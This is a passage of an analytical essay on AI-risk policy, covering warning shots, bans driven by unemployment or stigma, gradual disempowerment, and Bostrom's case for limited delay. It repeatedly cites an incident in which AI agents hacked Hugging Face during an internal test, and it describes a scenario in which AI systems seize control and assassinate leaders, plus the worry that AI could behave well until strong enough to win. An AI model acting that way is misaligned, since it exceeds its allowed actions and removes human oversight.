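In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe three obstacles to a worldwide ban on research into more powerful AI. Governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, the technology is too valuable to give up lightly, and a country that stops alone still faces the risks its rivals create. People might overcome these obstacles through reflection, as they did in ending slavery, but Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban.

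A warning shot is an incident that falls short of catastrophe and alerts people to a larger danger. It could convince doubters and help governments agree on what to ban, since they would all have the same dangerous capability in mind. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore. An accident that killed half of humanity would surely end AI research, but it is much less likely. To have these effects, a warning shot must also be clearly caused by AI and reveal a fault that is hard to correct. Otherwise, people will blame an operator or ask for a patch.

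This implies that safety research could make extinction more likely by preventing smaller accidents that would have led people to restrict AI. In one scenario, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident that does happen into a ban. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents to happen.

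They treat survival as depending on four layers of protection: technical limits on AI, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, and human oversight. In one example, the layers have a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of working, each assuming the earlier ones failed. The risk that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. On these figures, a backlash that doubled the chance of a ban to 40 per cent would reduce the risk to 16.2 per cent. But if campaigners neglected safety research to achieve this, and the chance of harmless goals fell from 50 to 33 per cent, the whole gain would disappear.

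The historical evidence for this protection is mixed. Some AI security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. But American reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting devices.

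### Unemployment instead of accidents

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also want a lasting ban but doubt that accidents will produce one. They question whether it is acceptable to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and after an enormous one it might be too late to act. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was strong enough to win.

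The worry that an AI system would wait to misbehave until it was unstoppable is weaker than it used to be. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* points out that AI capabilities have turned out to be uneven, so a system may be able to misbehave before it can do so successfully. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted before they were unstoppable.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on anger over lost jobs. If AI replaced workers in many industries within a few years, they would need time to retrain and find new work, and some wouldn't retrain if they expected AI to take the next job too. Workers in different countries would suffer the same shock at the same time and could recognise a common cause. Unions would organise them, and businesses that AI threatened to ruin might join them. This coalition could force governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer endangered employment,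 which would also prevent the far more powerful systems that might kill everyone.

The plan depends on rapid automation. If it were gradual, new kinds of work would appear, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that opponents of advanced AI might, "somewhat paradoxically", support accelerationist policies in the short run, and might also oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

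One objection is that AI could become dangerous long before businesses adopt it widely enough to cause mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need investors, who want profitable products, so job losses should come first. Events so far support the objection, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company before there was any general collapse in the jobs most exposed to AI. A company can also earn revenue from weaker models while it uses stronger ones for its own research.

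Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in the same journal that they knew of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of worries about automation. But petrol stations have to be near their customers, whereas an AI company can serve customers from almost anywhere. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence over Chinese policy. Rapid automation might even make a ban harder, because AI will be difficult to give up once the economy depends on it.

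### Moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral disgust could slow AI more than even draconian regulation. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn people against the technology. If AI research became shameful enough, talented people would leave the field and investors would withdraw. Banks, landlords and chip suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies.

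Stigma would also make laws easier to pass and enforce, as Miller believed it had with human cloning. People who thought AI research was evil would report secret projects, so a ban wouldn't need a police state. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that only a world government could enforce a ban, though a society where neighbours inform on each other has some of the same faults.

Miller was right that many people would come to dislike AI, but the people whose withdrawal would matter most show little sign of shame. SpaceX pitched its work to investors as a moral imperative, which a disgraced industry could hardly have done. Miller's forecast could still come true, though, because it covers the period up to 2043 and he did not expect a backlash over unemployment until 2028 at the earliest.

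His mechanism may be weakening in the meantime. Stigma works only on people, and as AI takes over more of the research, a few researchers who don't care what their neighbours think could accomplish what once took hundreds. Stigma could also drive away the people who study how to make AI safe, since most of the public probably wouldn't distinguish them from other AI researchers.

### A reason to welcome acceleration

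If fast, visible harm moves the public to act, someone who wants AI stopped has a reason to want more of that harm, and sooner. Such a person could support the same deregulation as an effective accelerationist, for the opposite reason. This reasoning resembles "the worse the better", the principle Noys criticised. Sterri and Skjelbred compare it to an old dispute among socialists over whether to oppose reforms that make capitalism more bearable. Unlike Land, they want the process to stop, and their plan works only if it stops in time.

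Some people might go further and cause the harm themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers using the number of AI accidents to decide when countries should relax an agreement. Anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions would then have a reason to cause accidents.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a regulator who wants a ban but lacks the political support for one, and so keeps safety rules loose in the hope of an accident. This regulator treats the victims as a mere means to protect other people. A regulator who keeps the rules loose to promote economic growth may foresee accidents without intending them, and many philosophers think this difference matters morally. But a regulator who isn't aiming for an accident can't expect one of a useful size, so humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

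Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never supported causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. This is a good defence of responding to accidents that nobody wanted. It fits less well with their suggestion that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage over licensing models in advance, because licensing is likely to prevent more accidents.

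Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their plan is ethically dubious but think job losses are easier to justify than accidents. Firms are normally permitted to replace workers with machines, partly because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. But their plan would ban more advanced AI before many of those benefits arrived. They would also intend the workers' hardship as a means of changing policy, and the same kind of intention makes Vredenburgh's first regulator objectionable.

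Workers are unlikely to follow people who helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that one group could push automation while another organised the workers. They admit that the plan might be self-defeating if it became known, which publishing it in a journal made more likely.

### Warnings that people miss

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, considers it callous to hope for disasters and doubts that they would help much. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients to minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. A reader of the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern's remark that a warning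 shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which calls for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists conditions a warning has to meet. For example, it must come in time and make people hostile to AI development instead of enthusiastic about it. Events that seem frightening enough often fail to meet one of these conditions.

| Event | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
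|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | Investigators may be unable to prove AI's role, and governments may want AI's help against the disease |
| AI that greatly speeds up military targeting | Much of it is secret, and armed forces want more of it |
| Armed robots that confront crowds | People may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| An AI-assisted attack on power or water supplies | Governments may buy more AI for defence, or blame a foreign enemy |

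A disaster can also be too large to serve as a warning. A severe pandemic might leave governments with no time for AI policy while AI companies carried on much as before. People may also learn little from even enormous harm. Covid-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, and countries have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

Other warnings are soon forgotten. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful hacking operations. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the sense of urgency had gone within a month. Soon afterwards an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and few people noticed.

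The Hugging Face attack had more effect, perhaps because it made a good story and AI companies themselves stressed its importance. It was still the subject of a Senate hearing more than two months later, which Liu (2026) describes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. But people drew different lessons from it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it chiefly as a reason to improve computer defences, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington that week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had turned the crisis to its advantage, because warning people that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

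Companies may keep racing even if they understand a warning perfectly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem mathematically, and a simpler example with invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose winning the race to advanced AI is worth 100 to a company and losing is worth nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster whose harm to the company is D. Winning is worth 100 − 0.1D and losing is worth −0.1D. The difference is 100 however large D is, so a warning that makes the disaster look worse doesn't reduce the incentive to win. If the company thinks the risk is 5 per cent with its own AI and 15 per cent with its rival's, the difference becomes 100 + 0.1D, so the warning makes it race harder.

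Both companies could also stop, which this comparison leaves out. If each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 10 per cent either way, racing is worth 50 − 0.1D on average, so both would prefer a joint halt once D exceeded 500. A warning can therefore protect people if governments use it to reach an agreement. It can also help if governments make companies liable for the damage, which lowers the value of winning.

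### When a backlash protects

Timing matters most, because governments can lose the ability to act. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, the critic of long bans) argues that this could happen as chips spread, algorithms improve and companies release dangerous models. Governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return, so *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that they take fairly cheap measures now to be able to restrain AI later. If they wait for an unmistakable disaster, they could act too late.

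A backlash also has to restrict the activity that creates the danger. Blocking a single data centre rarely does that, and a ban on using AI in workplaces would still allow research into stronger systems. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation doesn't cover how companies use models internally, which is where the July attack began. To prevent catastrophe, the rules need to cover the training and internal use of the most capable models while still allowing safety research.

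The rules must also be enforceable, and rivals must have some reason to accept them. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. As long as people fear that it would, a limit in one country will be under pressure, even if inspectors can check that companies obey it.

Finally, the protection has to survive a change of government. In 2023 President Biden ordered the leading AI companies to share safety-testing information with the government, and the Trump administration rescinded the order. That administration later became more cautious, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to Kahn and Forlini. Rules that depend on one president's opinion can appear and disappear quickly. A law with support in both parties would be more likely to last, so the growing partisan gap over the pace of AI is a bad sign.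 But a restriction that no later government could lift would be the permanent ban that Thiel fears. A law that a legislature can repeal but a president can't cancel alone would partly avoid both problems.

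## Catastrophe without fast progress

According to Premise 4, anything as bad as the worst outcome requires both fast growth and a backlash. This would be false if AI could ruin humanity's prospects too gradually to provoke a backlash that could protect people. In Hobbhahn's scenario, catastrophe follows fast growth without an effective backlash. The best-developed account of a disaster that requires neither fast growth nor a backlash is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

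### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies serve people's interests fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people, since a company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

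AI could replace people step by step. A company replaces its accountants because software does the same work for less, and later its managers because competitors that use AI make decisions faster. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. None of the steps requires a hostile machine or a sudden breakthrough, although AI must eventually become able to do nearly all the work people do.

A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If machines also do the work of soldiers, its leaders no longer have to worry that the troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas, too, have always needed human minds to spread, so ideas that destroyed the people who held them tended to disappear. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

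Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. People normally use one institution to correct another, as when they got parliaments to limit working hours in factories. But companies that don't need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, a government that depends on those companies' taxes will hesitate to restrain them, and citizens who get their news and companionship from AI may see nothing wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that humanity could lose its power, or die out, even if developers stop AI systems from seeking power.

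The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that advocates a tax on the use of AI, predicts that governments funded by AI will likewise lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. This error makes the record of rentier states look worse than it is. Saudi rulers share a good deal of money with their subjects, though very little power. Norway has oil wealth and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Still, even rentier states need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they show only part of what could happen with AI.

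People may lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If the humans in these teams replace their own judgement with the assistant's, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while humans still officially do it.

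### Decline without protest

A slow decline may never make people angry enough to stop it. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total the country earns from producing goods and services, according to the International Business Times. Suppose, for illustration, that this share fell by half a percentage point every year while the economy grew by 2 per cent.

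| Years from now | Employees' share of income | Size of the economy (today = 100) | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% | 100 | 49.6 |
| 25 | 37.1% | 164 | 60.9 |
| 49 | 25.1% | 264 | 66.2 |
| 78 | 10.6% | 469 | 49.7 |
| 90 | 4.6% | 594 | 27.3 |

Total pay would rise for almost half a century, and people who are getting richer seldom rebel. By the time total pay began to fall, employees would receive only a quarter of the country's income, and a strike would do much less damage than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence although their lives may be improving, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their needs. In this example, relative disempowerment continues for decades before total pay starts to fall. A backlash would be most useful in those decades but also least likely, which is roughly the opposite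 of premise 3's claim about backlash.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People can lose their wages without losing power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. People could also own the AI systems, through shares, pension funds or public funds, and live on the profits. A defender of the argument can answer that votes and property have value only while the state respects them. The states that pensioners rely on have always needed other people.

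AI might also help people protect themselves. If AI systems do what their users want, users can ask them where human influence is declining and how to restore it. But good advice wouldn't remove competitive pressure. A company may understand that automation weakens everyone's position and still lose business if it alone keeps its human managers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A recession, a war or a backlash could interrupt it. This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it doesn't support premise 4, because a backlash that interrupts the process prevents the disaster.

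The most important doubt is whether the loss of influence would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Powerless people have often gained power. The English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 had no vote, but their grandsons did. However, employers and armies needed those grandsons, and AI could remove that kind of leverage. Nobody has observed a society in which rulers don't need people, so the claim that the loss would be permanent rests only on theory.

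### So-so automation

AI doesn't have to be very good to weaken workers' position. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that is just good enough to replace people but hardly more productive than they are. Automation normally takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, and the money saved can raise demand for labour when it is spent on other things that people make. So-so automation, such as self-service tills, takes the tasks away without saving much money.

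Suppose a company pays 100 people $50,000 a year each to answer customers' questions, and an AI system can do the work equally well for $49,000 a year per job. The company replaces all 100 people and saves $100,000 a year, enough to pay two people to do something else. A system that cost $10,000 per job would also replace 100 people, but it would save $4 million a year, enough to pay 80.

Customers get no more answers than before in either case. The company with the expensive system also spends $4.9 million a year, partly on chips and electricity that somebody else could have used. Some of that money pays people who build and run data centres. But if the 100 people never found other work, the country would probably be poorer. Slow progress can therefore be worse for workers than fast progress, at least for a while. A government could tax the wealth created by a very productive AI to support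 the people the AI displaces, but so-so automation creates little wealth to share.

The latest American figures look a little like what widespread so-so automation would produce, which is ordinary productivity growth and a record low share of income for employees. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The year 2026 is also on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income.

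But the figures don't show that AI is replacing workers. The employees' share has drifted down since about 2000, long before companies could buy useful AI. The rest of gross domestic income consists of profits, rents, taxes on production and imports, the earnings of the self-employed and depreciation, which is the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age. AI chips lose value quickly. The data centre boom could therefore lower the employees' share through depreciation and chip makers' profits without costing anyone a job. An employee who quits to work freelance lowers it too. (The labour share of about 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the United States is higher partly because such measures usually include an estimate for the self-employed.)

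The productivity figure is even less informative, because growth of about 2 per cent a year is close to the average since the Second World War. AI may have had little effect so far, raised output in some industries while others did badly, or replaced many workers without producing much more. To tell which, researchers would have to compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times.

### AI as normal technology

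Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect slow change but consider it much less dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A company may produce a better model within months, but a hospital can't reorganise itself around the model that quickly.

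Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

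Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms familiar from earlier technologies, such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and weaker democracies. They consider these extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They think people will stay in control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. They concede that if a person has to approve every decision, people usually end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor wins, so they rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. It isn't clear that these would keep people in charge once AI systems did most of the auditing and monitoring. Their essay also excludes military AI, one of the likelier routes to catastrophe.

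Their view of restrictions partly resembles premise 3. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because they would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published later by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that the US government once restricted encryption software, which later made online banking possible. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. But the harms they mainly fear from restrictions are lost liberty, lost benefits and concentrated power, which fall well short of the catastrophe in premise 3.

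### The forecast of slowness after 2026

Rapid progress in AI capabilities can't refute this forecast by itself. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". However, their remarks about capabilities have not held up well. They wrote then that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but within a year AI was doing a growing share of Anthropic's research.

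Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about adoption has done better. Productivity growth has been ordinary, as they would expect. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they reply in the later essay, observed that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Adoption has been very fast inside AI companies, judging by the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, but this roughly fits their theory, because programmers can test their work and undo mistakes more easily than doctors can. The theory is less reassuring about danger, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside AI companies and wouldn't depend on adoption in slower fields such as medicine.

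Unremarkable productivity figures are also weak evidence that adoption will stay slow, since electricity had no visible effect on productivity for decades before its effect became large. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will not spread slowly once it exists. An AI agent can use the same software as the employee it replaces, so a company may not have to rebuild anything to adopt it.

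Slow adoption offers no protection against people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for their argument that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while companies develop it, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal test.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that AI's effects may not resemble those of earlier technologies even if they arrive gradually at first. Electricity replaced much muscle power, but people still decided how to use it. The forecast of slow adoption is therefore compatible with the fear of gradual disempowerment, and someone who accepts the forecast still has to ask where several decades of slow change would lead.

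### How bad the gradual scenarios get

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, allows a direct comparison of slow and fast futures. Its five scenarios combine fast or gradual progress with concentrated or dispersed development, and each has two endings.

| Scenario | Progress | Milder ending | Harsher ending | Where the harsher ending stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
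| Plateau | Gradual | Cheap, useful AI that most people can get | Cyberattacks, disinformation and public outrage | 2029 |
| Big AI | Gradual | Modest growth and uneven job losses | A few companies with more leverage than governments | 2028 |
| Diplomacy | Fast | A treaty that licenses advanced AI | A pause that weakens under US–Chinese rivalry | 2031 |
| Arms race | Fast | An armed stand-off between three blocs | War over Taiwan, with nuclear threats | 2028 |
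| Take-off | Fast | Abundance under AI management | AI systems seize control of the world | 2196 |

The gradual endings are clearly less bad than the fast ones. In the harsher ending of Big AI, American companies suspend their services in Europe during a dispute over regulation, and people who have lost their jobs to automation protest. In the harsher ending of Take-off, AI systems assassinate political leaders and build a successor that confines humanity to comfortable enclaves, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left. This contrast seems to support the belief that the worst outcomes require fast progress.

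Part of the difference arises because both gradual scenarios end by 2029, much too early for gradual disempowerment to run its course. The milder ending of Take-off continues until 2032 and includes a good deal of this disempowerment. AI systems run whole organisations, the people nominally in charge approve whatever the systems recommend, and many citizens withdraw from politics. The Centre presents this future as hopeful because the machines mostly look after people and humanity pauses to decide what it wants, but Kulveit and his co-authors would probably find it alarming.

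Backlash does little to cause the worst endings. Before the war over Taiwan, people in several countries protest against their governments' secrecy, with little effect. In Take-off, a bioterrorist attack makes the public furious, and governments respond mainly with controls on laboratories and better defences against disease. The harsher ending of Plateau comes closest to the precondition argument. A company makes an unexpected breakthrough, hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and outrage at the whole industry leads to bans on releasing powerful models openly. But most of the harm comes before the bans, and people are left constantly guarding against cybercrime.

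*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Centre's researchers consulted experts and systematically combined the main uncertainties, a method that shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Such scenarios also date quickly. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, replaced a set that officials had written only three years earlier. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls by late 2026, when in reality it was speeding up. Yet this acceleration doesn't rule out a gradual future, because AI research runs about 1.5 times as fast as before by 2026 in both the Big AI and Take-off scenarios.

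### "Worst" and "very bad" outcomes

Premise 4 is false for outcomes that are very bad but reversible. Mass unemployment, a government that ignores its citizens, and companies that can blackmail a continent could all result from gradual progress, and people might put up with them for decades.

Whether premise 4 holds for the worst outcomes depends largely on whether permanent disempowerment counts as one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would count it. A defender of the premise would then have to show that gradual disempowerment either can't happen or can always be reversed. Nobody has shown this, but nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is likely either, so the premise is unproven but not quite refuted.

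If only extinction counts as a worst outcome, gradual disempowerment is a weaker counterexample, because powerless people can survive for a long time. But the premise that catastrophe requires rapid progress still fails, because a pathogen that AI helped to design could in principle kill everyone after slow progress as well as fast, whether or not anyone protested first. The premise is more plausible only over a period too short for slow progress to produce such dangerous systems.

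A defender could also define progress as "fast" whenever institutions fail to keep up with it. Gradual disempowerment would then involve fast progress even if it took a century. This would make half of the premise true by definition, but the other half would still be false because people can lose influence gradually without any backlash.

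## What each view implies for policy

AI could lead to lasting disaster in several ways, so a policy that prevents one may make another more likely. A government that fears only speed will slow AI down, which is a mistake if the real danger is stagnation. Since nobody knows which danger is largest, it makes sense to judge each policy against all of them.

### Five policies and four dangers

Effective accelerationists want unrestricted acceleration, under which AI companies obey ordinary law and no special rules. Another option is to accelerate just as fast but share the gains widely, for example through a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. A halt stops companies from building more capable models for a fixed time or until they meet some condition.

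Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, comes from a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that these stay ahead of technologies that help attackers. He prefers defences that need no central authority. In 2025 he added a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency.

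| Policy | Danger from speed alone | From speed, then backlash | From slow change | From standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted acceleration | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Acceleration with shared gains | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Defensive acceleration | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Pacing | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| A halt | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |

These ratings are rough judgements. Unrestricted acceleration rates well only on avoiding stagnation, because new medicines and cleaner energy keep arriving. It leaves each company to decide how long to spend on safety while its rivals move ahead. It also gives the public many reasons for anger, including lost jobs and accidents, and no milder remedy than demanding a ban. It doesn't protect people from gradually losing influence, since companies would replace workers wherever that was profitable, although highly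 productive AI would create wealth to share.

Sharing that wealth makes a backlash over jobs less likely, but accidents and distrust could still cause one. People who own part of the AI economy would keep an income after their wages disappeared, for as long as the state respected their property. The policy gives safety researchers no extra time, so it carries the same risks from speed as unrestricted acceleration.

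Defensive acceleration helps with the risks of rapid progress because defenders would start with better tools, though better vaccines would not protect against an AI that deceives its developers. Preventing accidents would remove one cause of backlash but would not reduce the fear of unemployment. Decentralised tools may help people keep some independence from governments and large companies, but not their bargaining power as workers. Defensive acceleration is most effective against the risks of stagnation because it directly reduces the danger from existing weapons and diseases.

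Matthew Barnett, the critic of long bans, doubts that anyone can separate the helpful technologies from the dangerous ones. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as liquid helium production. He similarly expects specialised medical AI to achieve less than general-purpose agents, which are the systems that worry people. He is probably right about medicine as a whole, but a government can buy air filters or pay programmers to repair old software without waiting for general-purpose agents.

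Pacing deals with the danger of speed most directly, if the limits cover companies' internal models and rivals accept them. It also gives institutions time to adapt to slow change, though they may waste that time. The danger of standing still is modest because progress continues, but officials with the power to slow progress could also stop it.

A halt gives researchers the most time but stops them from studying stronger models, and capabilities could jump when it ends. If a frightened government imposed a halt on its own, work could move into secret programmes or to other countries. Companies could also keep replacing workers with existing models during a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that would preserve access to current, safe AI, so a worldwide halt need not mean giving up AI. A halt would be poor protection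 against the danger of technological stagnation only if it lasted for many decades.

Defensive acceleration and pacing are the only policies without a poor rating. They are also compatible, because pacing gives more time to build defenses, and a government could add shared gains to both. But the table treats the four dangers as equally likely. Someone who is nearly certain that stronger AI would kill everyone should prefer a halt despite its other faults, while someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to slow it down.

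### The case against delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this point to argue for haste. He spent much of his career warning about extinction, and Thiel counts him among the Antichrist's legionnaires. But he now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will still die if nobody builds it.

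Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone. The launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

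Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research may reduce the risk. On Bostrom's figures, about 2.5 per cent of the people who would have benefited die during each year of delay. If the current risk is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. The table gives the best delay under his mortality assumptions, using invented rates of safety progress and counting all future years of life equally.

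| Risk if launched today | Best delay if the risk halves every year | If it halves every 5 years | If it halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | None |
| 5% | 0.6 years | None | None |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very productive, a few years are enough, and if it achieves little, the main effect of waiting is that more people die. Bostrom finds the same pattern and concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years. But the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can expect to survive a long wait.

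The best length of delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses 0.75 per cent a year, since roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. The higher rate reflects the fact that the average person has only about 40 years left, because people die at higher rates as they age. For a delay of a few years, the lower rate is the better guide. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every five years, using the lower rate lengthens the best delay from about two years to about ten, or somewhat less once ageing is included.

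In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to quickly reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve quickly in the first months after companies achieve AGI, because researchers can learn most from the system they are going to release.

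This plan assumes that an advanced system does little harm until somebody deploys it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal test. It also places the pause when a rival has most to gain by overtaking and when, in Gan's model, the current system has become dangerous to operate. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous in the meantime.

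Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion with less mathematics. He has a commercial interest in speed because he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one, because nearly a billion people who could have been saved might die.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million over ten years, and even a very capable AI could not prevent them all. Barnett's principle still holds after this correction. If only people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths. If AI would have prevented every death in a given year, delaying it by that year saves as many expected lives as it loses when it reduces the risk by roughly 0.8 points. If AI would have prevented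 only half of those deaths, 0.4 points is enough.

Barnett thinks a delay would not make AI safer. Cars, aeroplanes and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. This argument works well for faults that societies can survive, but it is much weaker for an AI that might escape human control, because nobody could correct that mistake in the next version.

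### Whose lives count, and who decides

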